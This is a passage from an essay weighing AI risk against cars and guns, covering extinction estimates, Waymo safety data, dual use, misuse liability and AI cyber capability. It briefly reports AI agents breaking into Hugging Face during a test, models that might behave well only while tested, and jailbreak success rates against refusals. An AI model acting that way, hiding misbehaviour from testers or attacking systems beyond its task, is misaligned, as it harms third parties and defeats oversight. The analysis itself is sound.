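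Many published estimates are far above that level. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Spread evenly over the century's remaining years, that is more than three million expected deaths a year, nearly three times the road toll. Hubinger's 10% over a decade gives 82 million a year, about seventy times the road toll. Amodei's 25% can't be converted into expected deaths because he did not say how many people would die. But if his estimate covered the next twenty years, expected deaths would match the road toll even if only about one in ninety of his very bad outcomes were extinction.

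The Delphi figures give a much smaller result. If every catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities killed exactly a million people, a 21.5% chance of one over five years would mean 43,000 expected deaths a year, roughly the number of Americans killed by guns. If the catastrophes were purely financial, the expected deaths could be zero.

The comparison's most serious weakness is its sensitivity to the estimated probability of extinction. Nobody can tell a 0.014% annual chance from one ten times higher or lower, yet that difference decides whether AI appears more dangerous than cars. The permissive argument depends on AI's risk being no worse, relative to its benefits, than that of cars and weapons. Because the probability is so uncertain, calculating expected deaths can neither establish nor refute that premise.

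Two risks with equal expected deaths can also involve very unequal losses. At the present rate, road crashes would take about 7,100 years to kill 8.2 billion people, and in that time new generations would grow up and make cars safer. After extinction, nobody would be left to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people think the worst consequence of extinction would be the loss of everyone who might have lived later. A count of expected deaths among the living doesn't include that loss.

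Experience would not correct a bad estimate in time, either. As with the two dams, people would learn little from a century without disaster, because a world with a 0.014% annual chance of extinction would have a nearly 99% chance of surviving the century, and a world with ten times that risk would have an 87% chance. People can learn something from smaller incidents if someone investigates the causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs produced an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. The July investigation covered neither question.

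Philosophers also disagree about whether to multiply probability by loss when the probability is tiny and the loss vast. In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet in return for a reward the next day. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can promise a reward so large that the expected value favours handing over the wallet, yet doing so seems absurd.

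Treating every probability below some threshold as zero would prevent Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates a decision. But it could also mean ignoring the combined risk of many AI releases. If a thousand models each had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be about one in a thousand, yet every release could fall below the threshold and be treated as riskless.

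The mugging problem is less relevant to the larger estimates. A chance of 1 in 7,100 is higher than the average American's yearly risk of dying on the road, about 1 in 9,300, which people wear seat belts to reduce. Hubinger's 10% is large by any standard, so a critic would do better to question its accuracy than to argue that such probabilities don't matter.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

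Narayanan and Kapoor don't think policymakers should base decisions on these probabilities. They expect AI to change society over decades, slowly enough for people to deal with most of its harms as they appear.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument with the gap between inventing something and using it. A better AI model has little effect on the economy until companies build products with it and people change how they work. This tends to take longest where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity. They saw little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings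 and reorganise the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI's risks come mainly from its use rather than its development, so slow adoption would leave time to find and fix problems. Organisations would also try out AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model might behave well only while people are testing it, but they consider this an engineering problem that better AI will also help to solve.

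They prefer a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and stronger protection for power grids works against any attacker. They think restricting who can build powerful AI would leave everyone dependent on a few companies and would fail badly if one of those companies' models leaked. They also object to limiting people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

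In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI's development, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that policymakers can give speculative risks a low priority. The asteroid comparison supports the critics on the second claim. Astronomers who did not know whether YR4 would hit Earth had good reason to keep tracking it, and would have had good reason to prepare if the uncertainty had lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty about AI, but they oppose drastic restrictions in the meantime.

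The break-in at Hugging Face is a more concrete problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. Most of the agents ran on a model that had no customers, and they harmed other companies during a test, so slow adoption could not have protected anyone. OpenAI had also seen agents misbehave in a similar way less than two weeks earlier, and its fix failed almost immediately. The behaviour came to light during testing, as the theory would predict, and Hugging Face was able to shut the agents out. But most of the agents had already stopped by then, and the investigation did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

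Narayanan and Kapoor qualified their argument before the break-in, in their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which replied to the journalist Derek Thompson. They wrote that slow adoption is a reason to expect gradual changes in employment, but that it does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for safety depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools.

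They are fairly hopeful about defenders. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided humans at finding software flaws, and defenders have used them to make systems safer even though attackers could get them too. But they note that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage before defences caught up, and they expect the transition to more capable AI to be rough too, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Restricting access might help briefly, but they think rivals could match the best models within months.

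They also find the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, and they warn that without heavy investment, it may have to resort to the drastic restrictions they want to avoid. Their case for dealing with AI's harms as they appear therefore depends on preparations that they say the government has largely failed to make.

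## Self-driving cars compared with human drivers

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, are the only use of AI whose danger researchers can measure on the same scale as that of ordinary cars. They share roads with human drivers and can injure people in the same ways, and their operators must report crashes to NHTSA. The best data come from Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now operates in 15 American cities.

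### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
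|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so luck could explain some of the difference. But a fleet that averaged nine such crashes over this distance would rarely have as few as three, and even nine would be about 85% below the human figure.

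The human baseline comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo weights the baseline toward the areas where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. This correction favors Waymo in the comparison, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

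The baseline cannot adjust for the higher crash rates late at night because the mileage data do not show when people drive. It also averages all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo uses a model of a sober, attentive driver in simulations, but nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how far they drive.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have nobody inside to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag figures show a reduction similar to the one in injuries, which suggests that empty seats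 explain little of the difference.

The empty miles matter more when comparing trips. If a robotaxi drives two miles in total for every mile it carries a passenger, an 82% reduction per vehicle mile becomes about 64% per passenger-carrying mile, compared with a private car that makes no empty journeys. The reduction in serious crashes falls only from 95% to about 90%.

Waymo has a stake in these results, although it bases its method on peer-reviewed papers and publishes the data. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The researchers read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.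 The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, however, San Francisco had the largest reduction of the five areas, at 90%. The two analyses count different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

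Insurance claims provide a third measure. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. All three measures support the conclusion that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

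Death rates take far longer to compare than injury rates because deaths are much rarer. Suppose a fleet has the same death rate as the average American driver, 1.10 per 100 million miles, or 0.000000011 per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−0.000000011 × *m*). That chance falls to 5% when the expected number of deaths reaches about 3, which takes roughly 272 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000011). If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that it is safer than the human average.

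Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock introduced this calculation to the debate on self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. At the end of June 2026, Waymo's total was about a million miles short of the threshold of 272 million. It had grown by roughly 50 million miles since March, when Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million, so the fleet must have passed the threshold within days. At the same pace, it would have reached about 350 million miles by the end of November.

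Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car set off a pile-up in San Francisco that killed one person and injured seven, NBC Bay Area reported. Another vehicle hit an empty Waymo from behind as it waited in traffic. In August 2026, a human driver in Dallas hit a man who was crossing the street and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. The man died in hospital. Nothing in either account suggests that the Waymo caused the death.

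Leaving these deaths out would be unfair, because the human rate includes every road death regardless of fault. With one death, a fleet needs about 430 million miles to pass the same test, and with two, about 570 million. But counting the deaths in full is a little unfair to Waymo, since each crash involved several vehicles and the national rate counts each death only once. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor match for city driving. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

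A fleet can also fail this test while being much safer than people. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 272 million miles, with only a 22% chance of having none. The stronger evidence about deaths is indirect. Waymo has had far fewer serious crashes, and its cars don't speed or drive drunk, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. It would be surprising if they killed as many people per mile as human drivers do, but there have been too few miles to prove from the death count that they don't.

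### Recalls, investigations and other operators

Despite Waymo's low crash rate, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways in every city.

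A week later, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The second followed a collision and concerned police hand signals at junctions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says no one reported a collision or injury from the freeway incidents. But Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so we can infer little from its good results about the danger to a road crew on a closed freeway lane.

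Two other federal inquiries concern children. On 6 November NHTSA began examining whether a 2025 software update had stopped Waymos from passing school buses whose red lights were flashing. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Investigators are also studying a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, in which an unoccupied Waymo struck a nine-year-old crossing the road in a school zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

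These cases show how a robotaxi fleet's faults differ from a human driver's. A person who never learns to stop for school buses is a danger on one route, but a fault in Waymo's software can put thousands of cars at risk of making the same mistake at the same time. A good update can also correct the whole fleet at once, which nobody can do for human drivers.

Other operators are harder to judge. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles that people would probably have reported to the police, but they could not calculate crash rates. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, a January 2026 Bloomberg feature, has "We Don't Know" in its headline.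 That is fair for the industry as a whole, but too sceptical about Waymo's injury record.

Waymo's results don't show that its rivals' cars are safe, as Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, illustrates. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. Bloomberg reports that the robotaxi dragged her 20 feet as it rolled to the kerb, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped. She survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

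### People who die who would otherwise have lived

Suppose robotaxis replaced every car in the United States and road deaths fell by 82%, matching the reduction in Waymo's injury crashes. About 6,600 people would die each year instead of 36,640. Some of them would have died with human drivers too, but others would die because of software mistakes that a person would not have made. The injuries the pedestrian suffered under the Cruise robotaxi are a non-fatal example of such a mistake. Families would know which of their relatives had been killed by a software fault, but nobody could identify the 30,000 people saved.

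The simplest defence of robotaxis is that fewer people die. Waymo cites another RAND study, which modelled releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers against waiting years for much better ones, and found that the earlier release could prevent more harm. More driving could reduce this benefit, but at Waymo's injury rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

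A lower death toll isn't enough by itself, because it also matters who bears the remaining risk. In a hypothetical town, 90 people a year die inside cars and 10 die on foot. Robotaxis then cut deaths inside cars to 25 but raise deaths on foot to 15. Pedestrians now face 50% more risk, mostly for the benefit of people who ride. They would have a serious complaint, even though total deaths fell from 100 to 40.

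According to Waymo's figures, however, pedestrians and cyclists, who don't choose to ride in its cars, have seen some of the largest reductions in injury crashes. If the switch from human drivers lowers a pedestrian's own risk, it is hard to see what complaint she has about it in advance, even though she may turn out to be one of the few people a robotaxi hits. She was already exposed to cars, and the robotaxi replaces a more dangerous one. The makers of a frontier AI model could use this defence only if their model also replaced a greater danger to the same people.

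The averages could still hide increased risk for some groups. Children getting off school buses and workers in closed freeway lanes are the obvious candidates, because Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed in those situations. No published data show whether the overall risk to either group has risen or fallen. Until this is known, both groups have good grounds to demand a fix, and a regulator has good grounds to keep the cars away from them, however well the fleet does elsewhere.

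People also disagree about whether to hold a machine to a higher standard than a human driver. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Demanding perfection would lead to more deaths, because the usual alternative to a robotaxi is an imperfect human driver.

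Streetsblog USA argues that the average human driver is too low a standard. A company that writes one set of instructions for thousands of cars can foresee and correct mistakes in a way that a tired commuter can't, so it is reasonable to expect more of the company. That justifies tougher rules on reporting, testing and repairs, but not keeping a fleet off roads where it has already proved safer than human drivers. California's freeway ban comes close to this approach, because it restricts Waymo's cars where they kept failing and lets them keep driving on streets where their record is good.

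### Who let robotaxis onto the road

In October 2025 an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept "a death potentially caused by a robot" if robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall but a Waymo was directly involved in a fatal crash. "I think that society will," she replied, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that the challenge was making sure society set a high enough bar for companies, and that Waymo talks about such a death as a matter of "when" and plans for it.

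Mawakana was predicting how people would react, and she did not say that anyone had agreed to the risk. In California, the permission came from two state agencies. The DMV issues the permit to deploy driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. According to Fortune, city officials expressed doubts about safety in June 2023, as the commission prepared to vote on round-the-clock robotaxi services throughout San Francisco. The commission approved the services that August.

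It did much the same on a larger scale in August 2026, when it let Waymo expand in the Bay Area and Los Angeles and start services in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). San Diego's public broadcaster reported the news under the headline *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch in San Diego*.

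## Dual use and responsibility for misuse

When a fault in a robotaxi causes it to hit a pedestrian, its maker can usually fix the fault without making the car less useful. Harm that a user intends is a harder problem, because the technology may be working as it should. Andreessen would punish the people who misuse AI and leave the technology alone. How well that works depends on how closely a technology's good and bad uses are connected, and on who can prevent the bad ones.

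### The meaning of dual use

Export law defines dual use narrowly, as goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civil and military uses. The European Union and the United States publish lists of such items, and an exporter needs a licence to send them to certain countries or buyers. The lists include carbon-fibre winding machines, which can make air cylinders for firefighters or casings for missiles.

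In the broad sense, a technology is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, whether or not armies are interested in it. The US National Research Council's 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, on legitimate biology that could help someone make a weapon, helped spread this sense. Almost everything is dual use in this sense, including kitchen knives, so the label alone is no reason to ban or allow a technology.

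Cars kill mostly by accident. Nobody needs a car to be dangerous, so engineers could add seat belts and air bags without making cars worse at carrying people. But a gun is built to injure, and one that could not wound would be useless to both a police officer and a robber. Rules about guns therefore mostly concern who may have one.

A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens may learn which mutations help a virus spread, which is useful both to people who design vaccines and to people who want to start an epidemic. An AI model that is good at finding software flaws poses the same problem, because the software's owner can use its findings to fix the flaws and an attacker can use them to break in. But a laboratory can check everyone it admits, while an AI company may have hundreds of millions of customers it has never met.

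Autonomous harm, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, doesn't fit the idea of dual use very well, because no user chose the bad purpose.

### The argument that blame lies with the user

The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" is a short version of an argument that people also make about AI. In full it runs:

1. Misuse happens only when a person intends harm.
2. The law can deter that person by threatening punishment.
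3. The maker cannot prevent the misuse.

Therefore the user alone is responsible, and the maker should neither face restrictions nor pay for the harm.

For many products this is plainly right. A shop that sells a hammer to an ordinary-looking customer has not wronged the person that customer later attacks with it. But these premises don't show that the user *alone* is responsible, because one person can be fully to blame while another is also to blame. If a barman keeps serving a customer who can hardly stand and then hands him his car keys, the customer is fully to blame for the crash that follows. The barman is also to blame, for serving him and handing over the keys, and many American states let the victims sue the bar.

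Guns fit the argument less well than the slogan suggests. Most American gun deaths are suicides, in which the user is also the victim, so the threat of punishment is useless. In accidental deaths, nobody intended harm. The intention is usually clear in a homicide, but American police solve only a little over half of murders, and some killers expect to die in the attack.

Gun makers can't see who uses their guns, but they can learn a lot about where the guns go. In 2000 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, the federal agency that licenses gun dealers, reported that about 1% of dealers accounted for 57% of the crime guns traced to dealers still in business. Some of those dealers may have had more traces simply because they sold more guns. Cutting off the worst of them wouldn't stop most shootings, because traffickers could go elsewhere and many criminals use stolen guns. Still, a maker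 that keeps supplying a dealer with a long record of suspicious sales can hardly claim it had no way to reduce misuse.

The argument is stronger for cars. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and on New Year's Day 2025 a man in a pickup truck killed 14 in New Orleans. Police shot both drivers dead, and the threat of prison seems unlikely to have deterred either of them. But attacks like these account for a tiny share of road deaths, and no carmaker could have picked out the attackers from its millions of customers.

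Even so, safety features can limit an attack. When a man drove a hijacked lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin in December 2016, the lorry's automatic brakes stopped it after 70 to 80 metres, German media reported. The maker had fitted them to prevent ordinary collisions. Twelve people died in the attack, and more probably would have if the lorry had kept going.

### Whether AI companies can prevent misuse

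A hacker who uses an AI model to steal money fits the claim that misuse requires human intent. Hackers are hard to deter because many work from countries that will not extradite them, and some work for governments. Anthropic believed that hackers who used Claude in 2025 were working for a government. Deterrence is also a poor safeguard against attacks that could kill many people, because one person who doesn't care about punishment could carry one out.

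The claim that the maker can't prevent misuse is weakest for AI models that run on a company's own servers. The company receives every request and can refuse some of them, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, whereas a gun maker can't stop a gun from firing when someone aims it at a bystander.

These controls are far from perfect. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and attackers learn from their failures. But OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk, so ten attempts might get an attacker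 banned.

A deeper difficulty is that a model often lacks the context to distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email, which could be used for marketing or fraud. Security staff who test their own company's network make many of the same requests as criminals. Refusing all of these requests would hinder attackers but also take a useful tool away from defenders. AI companies can reduce the problem by checking who customers are before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities, much as gun dealers run cruder checks on buyers.

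A company loses most of this control if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run the model privately and retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse. The company has its best chance to limit misuse earlier, when it decides what the model will learn. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 before publishing the weights in November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

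That is a modest gain in safety. The model failed twice as many of the tasks as it would have otherwise, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It also left defenders with a weaker model for testing their own systems. Moonshot's experience suggests that a model can become good at hacking without studying many attacks, perhaps because hacking depends largely on programming skill.

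A maker can't prevent misuse it has never thought about. Safety standards for other products tell makers to consider "foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers need to do the same. They report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems. This is difficult because what a model can do depends on the prompts and software tools that people give it. But a company that hasn't tried to make such a list has no basis for saying that prevention is impossible.

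### AI's help to attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its hardest cyber test so far on 1 December 2026. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. AISI planted a weakness for the model to find in earlier tests, but not in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, says that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.

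| OpenAI model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came up with hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in earlier tests. A model first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the risk for all organisations.

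An ordinary criminal could do less with these models today than the results suggest, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended. But the models now have this ability, and the safeguards that restrict it depend on policy and can fail. If rival developers catch up and publish their models' weights, attackers will have a similar ability with no working safeguards.

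Four days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced a more fundamental discovery. They said that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before anyone found them. The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. They told the US government promptly and are withholding their methods.

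Evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. The largest public randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), had novices attempt laboratory work that could have harmful uses. Some had access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and the others had only the internet. The group with LLMs did not do clearly better. Many had expected this result, because laboratory work takes practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

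A later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models suggests another reason. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate on the same matters. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models were not much help to novices in a laboratory, but weak evidence about current models. Nobody has published a trial of similar size with newer models.

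AI does help novices a lot with biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a person who learned to use them well could gain even more. Solving such problems is still far from making a weapon, and the laboratory trial shows how much can go wrong in between.

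### AI's help to defenders

The same cyber results are also good news for anyone defending a network. If a model can break into a well-secured network for $168, a hospital or a water company can afford to have a model attack its systems every week, and can then fix the weaknesses it finds. A human team would charge many thousands of dollars for one such test.

AI systems can also repair software flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the final of a contest for systems that find and fix such flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Models have improved a great deal since then.

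Cryptography gives defenders an unusual advantage, because replacement standards already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward their own move to post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green had argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because organisations are changing their cryptography anyway and a hard test now would show which new methods deserve trust (quoted in Willison, 2026). His optimism depends on AI not defeating all the mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on. New standards also can't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded and may be able to decrypt later.

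Defenders have to act on what they learn, and many are slow to do so. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies also noted that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Some signatories sell both the models that create the danger and the tools for dealing with it, which is a reason to check their claims, though AISI's results support the warning.

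Biology is less favourable to defenders than software is. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and test, and then billions of people may need it. AI could speed up vaccine design and outbreak detection without changing how long it takes to make doses and give them to people. So even if AI helped both sides equally in the laboratory, attackers could have the advantage for a while.

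### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a new AI model adds to what was possible without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, urged researchers to measure it, because showing that a model gives out dangerous information proves little if a search engine provides it too. The laboratory trial measured marginal risk by comparing novices who had AI with novices who had the internet.

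Marginal risk has a weakness as a measure when companies release one model after another. Let *R*₀ be the risk before any AI model existed and *R*ₙ the risk once *n* models are available. The marginal risk of the latest model is *R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁, while the total risk that AI has added is *R*ₙ − *R*₀. The total is the sum of the marginal risks, so it can become large even if each one is small.

Suppose the yearly chance of some kind of deadly attack was 1% before AI, and each new model raises it by a tenth of its current level. The first model adds only 0.1 percentage points. After ten models the yearly chance is 2.6%, and after 24 it is 9.8%. Each company could truthfully say that its model raised the risk by only a tenth compared with what was already on the market, but together they would have made the attack almost ten times as likely.

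Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk has really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Those conditions would slow any loosening of requirements, but if several companies had the same rule, the least careful of them would set the baseline for the others.

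The company deciding about the 24th release could reasonably reply that holding it back would only lower the yearly chance from 9.8% to 9.0%, and that the world would lose all the good the model could do. Marginal risk correctly measures what that one decision changes, but it is the wrong measure for a government deciding whether to let the whole series of releases continue, because a government can affect all of them.

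The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. The victims end up in agony. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly because of what they do together. AI companies aren't trying to hurt anyone, and their models also do good, but a company still can't justify its conduct merely by pointing out that its contribution is small.

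Increases in risk aren't always small. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and the next two models in the table solved it every time. The baseline can also fall. Once organisations have moved to post-quantum cryptography, a model that can break the old kind will be much less dangerous than it would be today. A developer should therefore report the risk against both a fixed starting date and the latest rival model, and update both figures as defences change.

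### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons make it harder to say who the user is. The United Nations describes them as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A commander who launches one intends to kill somebody but may not know whom, and if the weapon attacks a school bus instead of a tank, neither the commander nor the programmer intended that. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

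The 128 states at those talks had to agree unanimously, and they failed to authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference instead asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

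### Who pays for the harm

People can owe compensation for harm even when they deserve little blame for it. A driver who glances away for a second and hits a cyclist may not be very blameworthy, but the cyclist still has hospital bills. Negligence law makes the driver liable for failing to take reasonable care, and nearly every American state requires drivers to carry insurance so that there is money to pay. But about one in seven American drivers is uninsured, the compulsory cover is often too small for a serious injury, and policies usually exclude harm that the driver intended.

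Carmakers can be held liable for injuries caused by defects in their cars. Until 1916 an injured American could generally sue only the business that had sold him the product. That year a New York court held Buick liable to a man whose car had collapsed because of a rotten wooden wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. In the 1960s courts began to hold makers liable for defects even when they had been careful, and to let injured bystanders sue as well as buyers.

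A 1968 case bears more directly on misuse. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design a car that was safe in a collision, because nobody buys a car to crash it. A federal appeals court rejected the argument and held that because crashes are foreseeable, the maker has to take reasonable steps to limit the injuries, even if a careless driver causes the crash.

American gun makers have much more protection. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Victims can still sue over some defects, a sale to someone obviously dangerous, or a maker's knowing violation of a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued the gun maker Remington under the marketing exception, and its insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

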